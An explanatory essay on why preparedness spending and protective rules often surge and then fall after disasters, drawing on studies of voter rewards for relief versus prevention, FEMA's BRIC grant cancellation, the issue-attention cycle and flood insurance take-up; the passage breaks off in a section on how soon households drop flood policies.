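# Why crises sometimes reduce investment in preparedness, from pandemics to financial crashes

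## What preparedness is, and how a crisis can reduce it

Preparedness is the spending, rules, institutions and legal powers that a society puts in place before a harmful event to prevent it or limit the damage. A smoke alarm is a household example. Relief is the money and help that people receive after an event has hurt them, such as a hotel room that a charity pays for after a house fire. Governments prepare when they build levees, stockpile vaccines and make banks hold capital against losses, and they provide relief when they send money to flooded families.

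Protection against a danger often grows after a crisis and then shrinks within a few years, sometimes to below its earlier level. Pandemic funding after COVID-19 and American bank rules after the 2008 crash both expanded at first and were then cut back. This is surprising because a crisis should strengthen the case for preparedness. Before any flood, officials who want a levee have to argue from probabilities, but afterwards everyone has seen a flood happen. The puzzle is why protection shrinks after the danger has been proven, and whether the crisis itself contributed.

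Specialists sometimes use these words more narrowly. In *Preparedness* (2017), the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines preparedness as the knowledge and capacity to anticipate disasters, respond to them and recover, with contingency plans, stockpiles and field exercises as examples. The broader sense also includes preventing the event, because the politics are much the same when somebody pays now for a harm that may never come. UNDRR's *Response* (2017) treats "disaster relief" as another name for response, the work of saving lives and meeting basic needs around the time of the disaster. Budget figures for relief and preparedness need careful reading because the categories overlap in practice. For example, a grant that rebuilds a washed-out bridge two metres higher is both.

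### Why people expect reform after a crisis

The usual account of how a crisis produces reform goes back to a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon on how issues reach the US government's agenda. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams" that run largely independently. The problem stream holds the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream holds ideas and worked-out solutions, many of them not yet matched to a problem. The politics stream includes who holds office, what interest groups want, and what officials take the public mood to be. A policy window is the short period in which the three come together, so that a law can pass. Suppose an engineer's levee plan has gone unused for ten years. If a flood then draws attention to the problem and a governor facing re-election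 wants to act, the plan can become law in months.

Kingdon called the flood in such a story a focusing event. Thomas Birkland defined this loose term more precisely in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 fits the definition badly because experts had expected a pandemic, it was not confined to one place, and it lasted for years.

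Some cases match the theory well. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto an Alaskan reef in 1989. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with ending a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists more such cases. In 1972 the public learned that researchers had for decades left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis. The scandal contributed to the National Research Act of 1974 and to the review boards that now vet research on people. A list like this leans towards events that people remember because rules followed, but this one has exceptions. The suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory led to attempts to ban some virus research, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy by the end of 2023.

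In Kingdon's theory, a crisis can open a window for reform, but reform doesn't always follow. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close unused because attention shifts to another problem before anyone has had time to work out a solution from scratch. The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, summarising Kingdon, gives several reasons a window may close, including that the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or the problem seems to have gone away. A weak law can make a problem seem solved and so end the demand for a strong one.

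A new law does not show that anyone has learned from the event, either. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) gives the example of the USA Patriot Act, which widened American police and intelligence powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years, and Congress passed the act before setting up the commission that investigated the attacks. Opponents of change can also delay a decision until the alarm has worn off and the debate turns to what the remedy would cost. Or they can dispute what the event meant. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the industry argued that the accident was a success because layered safety systems had worked.

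*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test of the expectation that disasters lead to better protection. It used reports in which 85 governments graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 disaster-protection goals. The study compared each country's average grade in 2007–2011 with its average in 2011–2015, and tested whether the change was related to the number or severity of disasters in the earlier period, relative to the country's own long-run average. It found no relationship with either. About three-quarters of the countries improved and about a fifth got worse. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident, while Chile, which also had unusually large losses, reported the second-largest improvement in the sample. Self-assigned grades are subjective and cover only national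 policy, so the study could have missed reforms in cities or in a single agency. Still, if disasters reliably led to better protection, the grades of 85 countries should show some sign of it.

Economists have a parallel idea, the "crisis hypothesis" that economic crises induce reform. Mahmalat and Curran (2018) write in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* that it is one of the most widely accepted ideas in their field, but that its mechanism is still not fully understood. Drazen and Easterly (2001) found that countries did better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation, but they found no such pattern after large budget deficits or shrinking output. So the kind of crisis seems to matter, and for inflation the size does too.

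### Three outcomes that look alike

People use "cutting preparedness after a crisis" to mean several different things. In an invented example that shows the differences, a country spends $100 million a year on flood preparedness and $20 million on flood relief, and then has a large flood. The table shows three paths its budget could take, in millions of dollars. Relief is omitted from the two left-hand paths because it jumps in the year of the flood and soon returns to 20.

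| Year | Surge that decays: preparedness | Fall below the old level: preparedness | Shift to response: preparedness | Shift to response: relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 (flood) | 150 | 150 | 90 | 110 |
| 2 | 140 | 130 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 75 | 80 |
| 4 | 105 | 85 | 70 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

In the surge that decays, spending returns to its level before the flood. A newspaper could truthfully report that flood protection had lost a third of its budget since the peak, but the country has still spent an extra $115 million along the way. In the fall below the old level, the country ends up with a smaller programme than if the flood had never happened and spending had stayed at 100. Even so, the early surge keeps total spending since the flood above the no-flood total until the eighth year. Anyone who stopped counting in year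 3 would also have mistaken this path for a return to normal.

Inflation makes those two paths harder to tell apart. At 3 percent a year, $100 million in year 5 buys what about $86 million bought before the flood, so a return to the old figure is a cut in real terms. It is also effectively a cut if the budget was already growing, or needed to grow, when the crisis struck.

The shift from preparedness to response is the easiest to miss because total spending rises. Flood spending goes from $120 million to $150 million while preparedness funding falls by 30 percent. Nohrstedt and colleagues mention a school of thought that expects this shift wherever disasters are frequent, because recovery uses up the money for prevention. However, their own data do not show that this explains the lack of reform.

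*The Rising Cost of Fire Operations*, published by the U.S. Forest Service in August 2015, shows how bad fire seasons could take money from prevention. The agency then paid for firefighting out of its ordinary budget, and each year it requested the average cost of the previous ten years. A run of bad seasons therefore raised the firefighting budget and left less for everything else. Between the 2014 and 2015 budgets, funding for putting out fires grew by $115 million and other programmes lost the same amount. When a season cost more than planned, the agency took more money from other accounts, sometimes including restoration projects that make future fires less likely or less severe. Congress usually repaid the money, but by then the season's work had suffered. Fire's share of the agency's budget rose from 16 percent in 1995 to 52 percent in 2015.

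Those shares overstate the move away from prevention. The fire budget included keeping crews ready, which is itself preparedness, and the rest of the agency's budget also paid for things like campgrounds and roads. The agency also had an interest in showing how badly the arrangement hurt it. The budget for managing vegetation and watersheds, which includes forest restoration, is a better measure. It fell 24 percent after inflation from 2001 to 2015.

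### After a crisis, or because of it

Saying that a crisis caused a cut means that preparedness would have been higher without the crisis. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and there is nearly always another possible explanation for the cut. A new government may have come in with different priorities. Tax revenue may have dropped, so that every programme lost money. Or the people in power may favour smaller government and would have cut the programme anyway.

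A researcher can test each rival explanation. If a shortage of money caused the cuts, programmes unrelated to the crisis should have lost about as much as the one being studied. If the cause was a general dislike of regulation, industries with no recent crisis should also have been deregulated. If the cause was a change of government, the cuts should have begun after the handover, and similar places where the same party took power should have had them too, whether or not the crisis reached them.

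The most useful evidence usually comes from comparing a place hit by a crisis with a similar place that was not. Suppose a flooded country's preparedness budget falls from 100 to 80, while an unflooded neighbour's falls from 100 to 85. If the two budgets would otherwise have moved together, something common to both countries probably explains 15 of the 20 points lost, and the flood explains at most about 5. The study by Nohrstedt and colleagues makes this comparison on a large scale. Roughly one government in five reported weaker policy, but the declines were not clearly tied to disasters, so a critic who blamed post-disaster neglect could have been wrong about many of those countries. An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects, with disasters strengthening policy in some places and weakening it in others, so a particular disaster may still have caused a particular cut.

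The timing of a decline also helps show whether a crisis caused it. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work Birkland draws on, found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was no longer politically viable by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. At most, the accident sped up the decline, although many people believe it ended the construction of new nuclear plants in the country.

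When researchers can't make comparisons, they can trace the steps from the crisis to the cut. The Forest Service case is persuasive because a written budget rule meant that costly fires left less money for other work, and the agency's accounts show the transfers. Statements by legislators are weaker evidence but still useful, especially if those who repealed a power cited how officials had used it during the emergency. Such tracing is often hard. In *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?*, Kirk, Ricart and colleagues (2025) reviewed 99 papers on hazards to farming, forestry and fishing, and concluded that the many sectors and levels of government involved make it difficult to attribute a political change to an event. The changes they found were often small, such as a review of existing policy.

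A crisis can itself produce the rival explanations for a cut, which complicates all of these tests. A financial crash lowers tax revenue, and a badly handled epidemic can bring down a government. If the lost revenue or the new government then leads to cuts, the crisis caused them indirectly. A researcher who subtracts the effect of the budget squeeze or the election would then miss part of the crisis's effect.

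### When a cut is reasonable

A cut after a crisis can be justified, even when the crisis caused it. Some of the surge in spending may have gone to one-time purchases, such as a levee, which costs far less to maintain than to build. Emergency powers may have been meant to lapse. Some crisis measures were poor from the start. Nohrstedt and colleagues note that pressure to "do something" can push politicians into hasty or disproportionate responses that mainly show resolve.

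In principle, a measure is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a flood rule costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a billion-dollar flood from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. It prevents $5 million of damage a year on average, so on those numbers alone repeal makes sense. If it lowered the chance to 0.5 percent, it would prevent $15 million a year, and repeal would cause a net loss. But nobody knows these percentages well for rare disasters. People tend to overestimate them just after a disaster and underestimate them after some quiet years, so both the original measure and its repeal can be overreactions.

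### How a crisis could weaken protection

Several mechanisms could lead from a crisis to weaker protection, and more than one can operate at once:

- Voters may reward politicians for relief, which they can see, more than for prevention, whose success leaves nothing to look at.
- Concern may fade while the cost of protection stays, so that people drop their insurance or resist paying its full price.
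- Emergency money may come in one-off sums that run out when the emergency ends, a pattern known in public health as the panic-and-neglect cycle.
- Protective measures may provoke a backlash against the officials who imposed them, particularly once views of the threat follow party lines.
- Industries may go on lobbying against new rules after the public has stopped watching, which is part of what the legal scholar John Coffee calls the "regulatory sine curve".
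- A threat may turn out milder than feared, and people may conclude that the precautions were unnecessary.

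## Why voters reward relief more than prevention

A politician who pays for prevention spends the money now, but the benefit may come long after the next election. Suppose a town has a 2 percent chance each year of a flood that would cause $500 million in damage, and a $40 million levee would prevent $400 million of it. On average, the levee would save $8 million a year, so it would pay for itself in five years.

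The mayor, however, faces voters every four years. Each year has a 98 percent chance of passing without a flood, so the chance of a four-year term without one is 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent. If no flood comes, voters see a $40 million bill and a levee that has not yet stopped anything. Even over fifty years, there is a 36 percent chance that no flood comes.

When a flood comes, voters see the $100 million of damage that the levee failed to prevent, but not the $400 million that it did prevent. A mayor who never built the levee has $40 million to spend on things that voters notice, and can still hand out relief after a flood. If voters are grateful for the relief, skipping the levee may win more votes whether or not the flood comes.

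### Relief won votes and preparedness did not

That conclusion depends on how voters behave. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested it on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families, and help for local governments with clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control works, grants to reduce future damage, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They looked at how each kind of spending related to the vote for the president's party.

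Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, because places that receive a lot of disaster money differ from the rest in many other ways, which would make a simple comparison between counties misleading. They also subtracted the national swing. If the president's party gained 2 points across the country and 3 points in a county where relief had just jumped, they would try to explain only the extra point.

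They also held constant disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county. The previous vote matters because presidents seem to favour their supporters. For each extra percentage point a county had given the president's party last time, it received about 1.8 percent more relief. These controls do not rule out every other explanation. For example, an administration that sends more money to a county may also campaign harder there.

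An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra then tested possible reasons. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the explanation. Larger projects did not win more votes than smaller ones. Earlier preparedness spending also won no more votes in counties that then suffered heavy damage, although in two of the four elections tested, the other party had been in power when the money was spent.

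Voters rewarded only the relief that was paid to individuals. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, earned no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore care more about whether money goes to households or public works than about whether it is spent before or after a disaster. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data could not show whether voters would reward preparedness spending if it were paid directly to households.

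Federal budgets were consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per resident in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per resident over the same period. If a large new programme of grants to fire departments is included, preparedness spending rose to $3.55, but most of those grants were a response to the terrorist attacks of 2001.

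Healy and Malhotra also found that relief increased where disaster damage increased, while preparedness spending did not respond measurably. Yet until 1995, federal policy directed some preparedness money to places that had just had a disaster. Similarly, Nohrstedt and colleagues found that disasters had no clear effect on national protection policies.

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Voters' indifference would do little harm if preparedness did not work. To estimate its value, Healy and Malhotra related the damage in each county to preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. They found that 1 percent more spending went with about 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. They turned this into dollars as follows:

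- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 percent more would cost $6.7 million.
- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and 0.105 percent of that is about $49.4 million.
- Dividing the second figure by the first gives about $7.37 of damage avoided per extra dollar, within one cycle.

A levee keeps working after its first four years, so the estimate also includes later savings. It is based on the assumptions that the money could have earned 4 percent a year elsewhere and that the protection wears out at about 6 percent a year. Under these assumptions, each four-year cycle's savings are worth about 68 percent of the previous cycle's. If the first savings arrive four years after the spending, each dollar returns about $5.00, then $3.40, then $2.30 and so on, for a total of about $15.

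The $15 that researchers and campaigners often quote is very uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105 implies a range from about $3 to $27, even if the other assumptions hold. The $15 is also an average over the projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the best unfunded project would probably save somewhat less. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, cites expert estimates of between $4 and $15. More preparedness would be a good investment even at the low end of these ranges.

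### What people want when researchers ask them

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic on the basis of votes, which are only indirect evidence of what people want. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, preparedness got only about 3 percent of what the federal government spent on the two between 1985 and 2010, or about one dollar for every thirty spent on relief.

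They also tested whether living through a disaster makes people keener on preparedness, and found no sign that it does. Respondents who reported the most disruption from disasters over the past ten years gave preparedness only 0.6 percentage points more than those who reported the least, well within the margin of error. County records of damage and injuries gave similar results, so poor memory is unlikely to explain the finding. Patience was a better predictor, with the most patient respondents giving preparedness about 2 points more than the least patient.

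This survey could not measure how people feel in the weeks after a disaster, when concern is probably highest. It also counted problems as mild as a closed road. But if disasters turned many people into lasting supporters of prevention, some of them should have appeared in the results.

Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of respondents that preparedness greatly reduces damage, and that more of it could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave preparedness about $5 million more than people who received no such information, who gave it $44 million on average. Describing the forms that relief can take had no effect.

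In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. Average support was about 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million, and nearly 5 points higher when it cost $2 million. Republicans supported the dam less than Democrats did, but the lower cost raised support by about the same amount in both groups. Because respondents answered immediately after reading the information, neither experiment shows how long the effects last.

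Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea of the myopic voter more directly. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. More respondents still favored prevention than relief after reading arguments for both. Before the survey brought up either, about as many people mentioned prevention as relief.

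The same survey asked about imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had declined to. Spending more on prevention increased respondents' willingness to vote for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. This is almost the reverse of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections.

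Surveys can overstate support for prevention. Gilens and colleagues defined it for respondents as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works, so they also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures put 11 measures that dealt only with disaster preparedness before voters at general elections. Nine of them (82 percent) passed, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put to voters at those elections. One more defeat would have put preparedness slightly below that average. The results suggest that voters are willing to pay for prevention, but 11 measures are too few to show that they are especially keen on it.

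One of the successes was a 2006 California measure that raised $4.1 billion for flood control. A year after Katrina, it won 64 percent of the vote statewide and 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not protect. Healy and Malhotra suspect that only very prominent disasters raise support for preparedness spending, and that the effect soon wears off. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, although the change in the question may account for part of the drop.

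Gilens and colleagues found a milder decline after COVID-19. Between their 2021 and 2023 surveys, support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points and support for more relief spending fell by 3.0 points, but respondents still put prevention first.

### Voters, legislators and visibility

Voters probably reward prevention less than relief mainly because they seldom know who provided the prevention and receive nothing personally from it. Most do not seem to dislike prevention, and legislators make the problem worse by underestimating how much their constituents want it.

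The surveys and the election results would be consistent if voters don't know who funded prevention. Gilens and colleagues argue that Healy and Malhotra measured what earned votes, which can differ from what people want. A voter may favour levees but never learn which politician paid for one. People are more likely to hear about relief, because news coverage of disasters tends to concentrate on the immediate damage. In the survey about governors, by contrast, every respondent knew what each governor had done.

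Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test this explanation, but they offer one suggestive case. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the vote for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, shifted 1.9 points more in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain that gap. Publicity can also change what officials do. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. The officials became more willing to support repairs, even if that required a substantial tax increase.

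Voters may need to see relief and also feel that they gained something from it themselves. People can easily see crews clearing debris after a hurricane, but this kind of relief won the president's party no votes.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues' summary of the study, people who learned what their state spent on each thought that both amounts should be about six times as large. Legislators were also open to spending more on preparedness, but they wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and they reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness. Information about past losses could increase support for preparedness, which is useful because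 it does not require anyone to trust a forecast.

The legislators were wrong about what people wanted, but if they also believed that relief wins more votes, the presidential election results support that belief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, tells officials that they are wrong if they assume voters will not reward prevention or may punish it. The evidence is good that voters don't punish prevention, since Healy and Malhotra found no clear penalty for preparedness either. A reward is less certain and probably depends on officials making sure that voters notice what they did.

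### The cancellation of FEMA's BRIC grants

In April 2025 FEMA cancelled Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), the largest American programme of competitive grants for protection before disasters. It began under a 2018 law from Donald Trump's first term. According to Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication, it paid for projects ranging from flood levees to tornado safe rooms. Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) puts local demand over the first four rounds at $15.7 billion in requests, more than three times the $4.8 billion on offer.

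But after about five years of the programme, few towns can have had a finished project for voters to see. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. By March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 BRIC grants, but it had paid out only $62 million and closed out 37 of the grants.

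FEMA announced the end of BRIC on April 4, 2025, and said it would take back any money it had not yet distributed. Twenty states sued in July. The acting head of FEMA then told the court that the agency "has not ended the BRIC program, contrary to publicity otherwise". In August the judge barred the government from spending BRIC money on anything else, and on December 11 he ruled the termination unlawful. FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable. The states went back to court in February 2026, and on March 6 the judge set deadlines. FEMA reopened the programme on March 25 with $1 billion in new grants (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*).

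BRIC exists again, but it has lost a lot of time. FEMA awarded no BRIC grants between April 2025 and March 2026. By the end of March it had formally committed only $1.0 billion of the $4.6 billion it had selected for funding in earlier rounds. Applications for the new round closed on July 23. In November 2026, CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* described FEMA as behind on approving major projects to protect against floods, earthquakes, fires and landslides. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reports that some communities have scaled back long-planned work. The court ruling also does not require FEMA to fund any particular project or prevent it from replacing BRIC with a different mitigation programme.

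Earlier disasters probably did not cause the cancellation. FEMA called the programme wasteful, and its advisory (FEMA, 2026) described returning BRIC to its "original, statutory intent". The timing points to the new administration. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and GAO's *DHS Grants* says that he directed federal agencies early that year to review and terminate grants. The pressure on grants extended well beyond disaster protection. Party alone does not explain the decision, since FEMA launched BRIC during Trump's first term.

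There is no good evidence that relief costs motivated BRIC's cancellation, though disasters may have contributed indirectly through the budget. Much of BRIC's money came from the Disaster Relief Fund, which also pays for relief. In May 2025, FEMA told Congress that it had made money previously set aside for BRIC available within that fund. This could have led FEMA to shift money from preparedness to response, as costly fires forced the Forest Service to do, but government lawyers told the court in July that nobody had repurposed BRIC money.

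A new administration ended BRIC within months of taking office, even though wildfires had destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles about three months earlier. The incoming administration of George W. Bush had likewise cancelled Project Impact, another prevention programme, in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme was credited with helping to limit. The weak electoral reward for prevention may have made these programmes easier to cut, although nobody has yet tested this with voting data for BRIC.

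## How concern fades after floods, and how flood insurance reform was reversed

The drop in concern about levees in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina is an example of fatigue, the loss of public and political attention to a threat after a period of intense concern. Federal flood insurance records are a good way to measure how quickly this happens, because American households decide every year whether to keep paying for coverage. Congress also used flood insurance to raise the price of living in risky places, then changed its mind within two years.

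### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of fading attention comes from Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs argued that public interest in most American domestic problems rises and falls in a regular cycle, largely regardless of whether the problem itself is getting better or worse. The cycle has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but few other people notice. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public takes an interest.
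2. In the stage of "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", dramatic events frighten the public, and people believe that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People then learn what a solution would cost. It may require large sacrifices as well as money, because many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others avoid a subject that makes them anxious, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually entering its second stage.
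5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention.

Downs expected public concern to fade for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting to watch. Floods fit this description well, since most people are never flooded, many owners and builders profit from cheap development near water, and floods make less interesting television once the water recedes.

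Downs argued that agencies and programmes created during the second stage almost always survive, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention afterwards than it did before. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up in the 1960s to fight poverty. It is a weaker example now, because Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although some of its programmes, such as Head Start, still exist.

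Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak decade. Where the data covered the years on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards than before. Activity is only a rough measure of protection, because it includes abolitions and misses budget cuts. But the government also tended to create more new organisations after the peak than before it. If Downs was right, fading attention alone should cause protection to surge and then decline to slightly above its old level. A fall below that level would need another cause.

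### Judging a risk by the examples that come to mind

While Downs described the public as a whole, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that individuals often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit known as the availability heuristic. Someone whose street flooded last spring can easily picture the flood. Twenty years later the memory is fainter, and a neighbour who has just moved in has no memory of it, though the chance of another flood may be the same in each case.

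The habit often works because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it works badly for rare disasters, which can be vivid for a few years and then barely come to mind for decades. If people judge floods this way, demand for insurance should jump after a flood and then fade, and floods that people only saw on television should also raise demand somewhat.

### How many households buy insurance after a flood

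Ordinary American home insurance does not cover floods. Since 1968 the federal government has offered separate flood cover through the National Flood Insurance Program, which FEMA now runs. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) used the program's records to study how beliefs change. During the period studied, the government set the premiums, and a flood did not raise a house's premium. Average rates rose by less than 1.5 percent a year after inflation between 1996 and 2005. Price changes were therefore unlikely to explain a sudden change in the number of policies.

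Gallagher counted the policies per resident in each town every year from 1990 to 2007. A town counted as flooded if the president had declared a flood disaster in its county and the government had paid to repair public property in the town itself. As Healy and Malhotra did with counties, Gallagher compared each town with itself over time, and subtracted the statewide trend. This shows the effect of the flood if, after those adjustments, chance determines which towns flood in a given year. The number of policies showed no trend in the years before a flood, which supports that assumption.

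In the year of a flood, policies per resident rose by 8 percent. They peaked the following year at 9 percent above the pre-flood level. At that peak, a town that had 1,000 policies before the flood would have gained about 90, and most of its uninsured households would remain uninsured. The number of policies then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The same rise and decline followed when a town flooded again, and expensive floods had about the same effect as cheap ones.

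*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), a study of Georgia's counties from 1978 to 2010, also found that floods raised purchases but that the effect soon faded.

The rise in insurance in flooded towns may only partly reflect greater worry about floods, because federal law requires some people who accept disaster aid to hold flood insurance afterwards. Gallagher's results for towns that did not flood are therefore especially useful.

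American television stations serve regional markets, some of them very large. The Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles, from near the Canadian border to Iowa. Gallagher could therefore distinguish towns close to a flood from towns that only received the same local news. In unflooded towns that shared a television market with a flooded town, the number of flood insurance policies rose by about 3 percent, a third of the effect in flooded towns, and stayed higher for about six years. Towns hundreds of miles from the flood reacted as much as nearby ones in the same market. Once Gallagher accounted for television, being near the flood made little difference, except in the nearest counties.

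Television stations in markets with a major flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. People in the same market may also have heard about the flood from friends and relatives in the flooded towns. Either way, the news did not seem to make them think harder about their own risk. Homeowners reacted no more strongly when the flood hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own, although that flood should have been the most informative.

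### Forgetting or rational updating

A jump in demand after a flood is not irrational in itself. A flood is evidence about how often a place floods, and a careful person would raise their estimate. Gallagher tested whether homeowners were doing this by using a Bayesian model, in which people begin with an estimate and revise it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. If a town has had S floods in t years, a homeowner who takes all of them into account would estimate the yearly chance of a flood as:

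(S + α) / (t + α + β)

The homeowner's starting belief has the same effect as adding α imaginary years with a flood and β imaginary years without one to the real record.

In an invented example, two towns have each had 5 floods in 50 years. Their residents started with α = 1 and β = 9, so they now put the yearly risk at 6/60, or 10 percent. In year 51 one town floods and the other does not, and then neither floods for ten years. The table shows what residents would believe if they remembered every year perfectly, and what they would believe if each past year, with or without a flood, lost a fifth of its remaining weight annually. In the second case, I assume the older floods together still count as 0.4 of a flood in year 51.

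| | Flooded town | Unflooded town | How much higher in the flooded town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect memory, year of the flood | 11.5% | 9.8% | 17% |
| Perfect memory, ten years later | 9.9% | 8.5% | 17% |
| Forgetting, year of the flood | 16.0% | 9.3% | 71% |
| Forgetting, ten years later | 7.7% | 7.0% | 10% |

If residents remembered past floods perfectly, worry would fall in both towns as dry years passed, but it would stay 17 percent higher in the flooded town. Later floods in both towns would narrow this gap only slowly. If residents forget, the gap starts large and then nearly closes, which is much closer to how people actually bought insurance.

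Gallagher tested both versions on flood records from 1958 to 2007, using several starting beliefs and rates of forgetting. The perfect-memory version could not produce both the large jump and the fast decline. Among the versions that fitted the data acceptably, the best always gave older floods less weight.

This does not prove that individual people forget. The availability heuristic would produce the same pattern, and so would newcomers who know nothing about floods before they arrived. About 5.5 percent of a typical county's residents had moved in within the past year. At that rate, about 40 percent of residents would be newcomers after nine years. When Gallagher assumed that people remembered perfectly but knew only about floods since their arrival, many versions of the model still fitted the data.

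The direct evidence that newcomers explain the decline is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back quickly in growing towns and hardly at all in shrinking ones, as this explanation predicts. But counties with high migration did not show a bigger jump after a flood than counties with low migration. Whether or not newcomers are the cause, awareness of the flood fades in the town even though the official flood maps are public. Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a group of cancer cases that occurred within three years of one another. People's reactions to those cases were consistent with perfect memory, which suggests that the long gaps between floods help explain why concern fades.

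### How soon households drop their policies

Many people drop their flood insurance without moving, so moving cannot explain all the lapses. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed every new federal flood policy from 2001 to 2009. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73 percent were still in force after one year, 49 percent after two and 20 percent after eight. The median new policy lasted between two and four years, while the median American had lived in the same home for five or six years.

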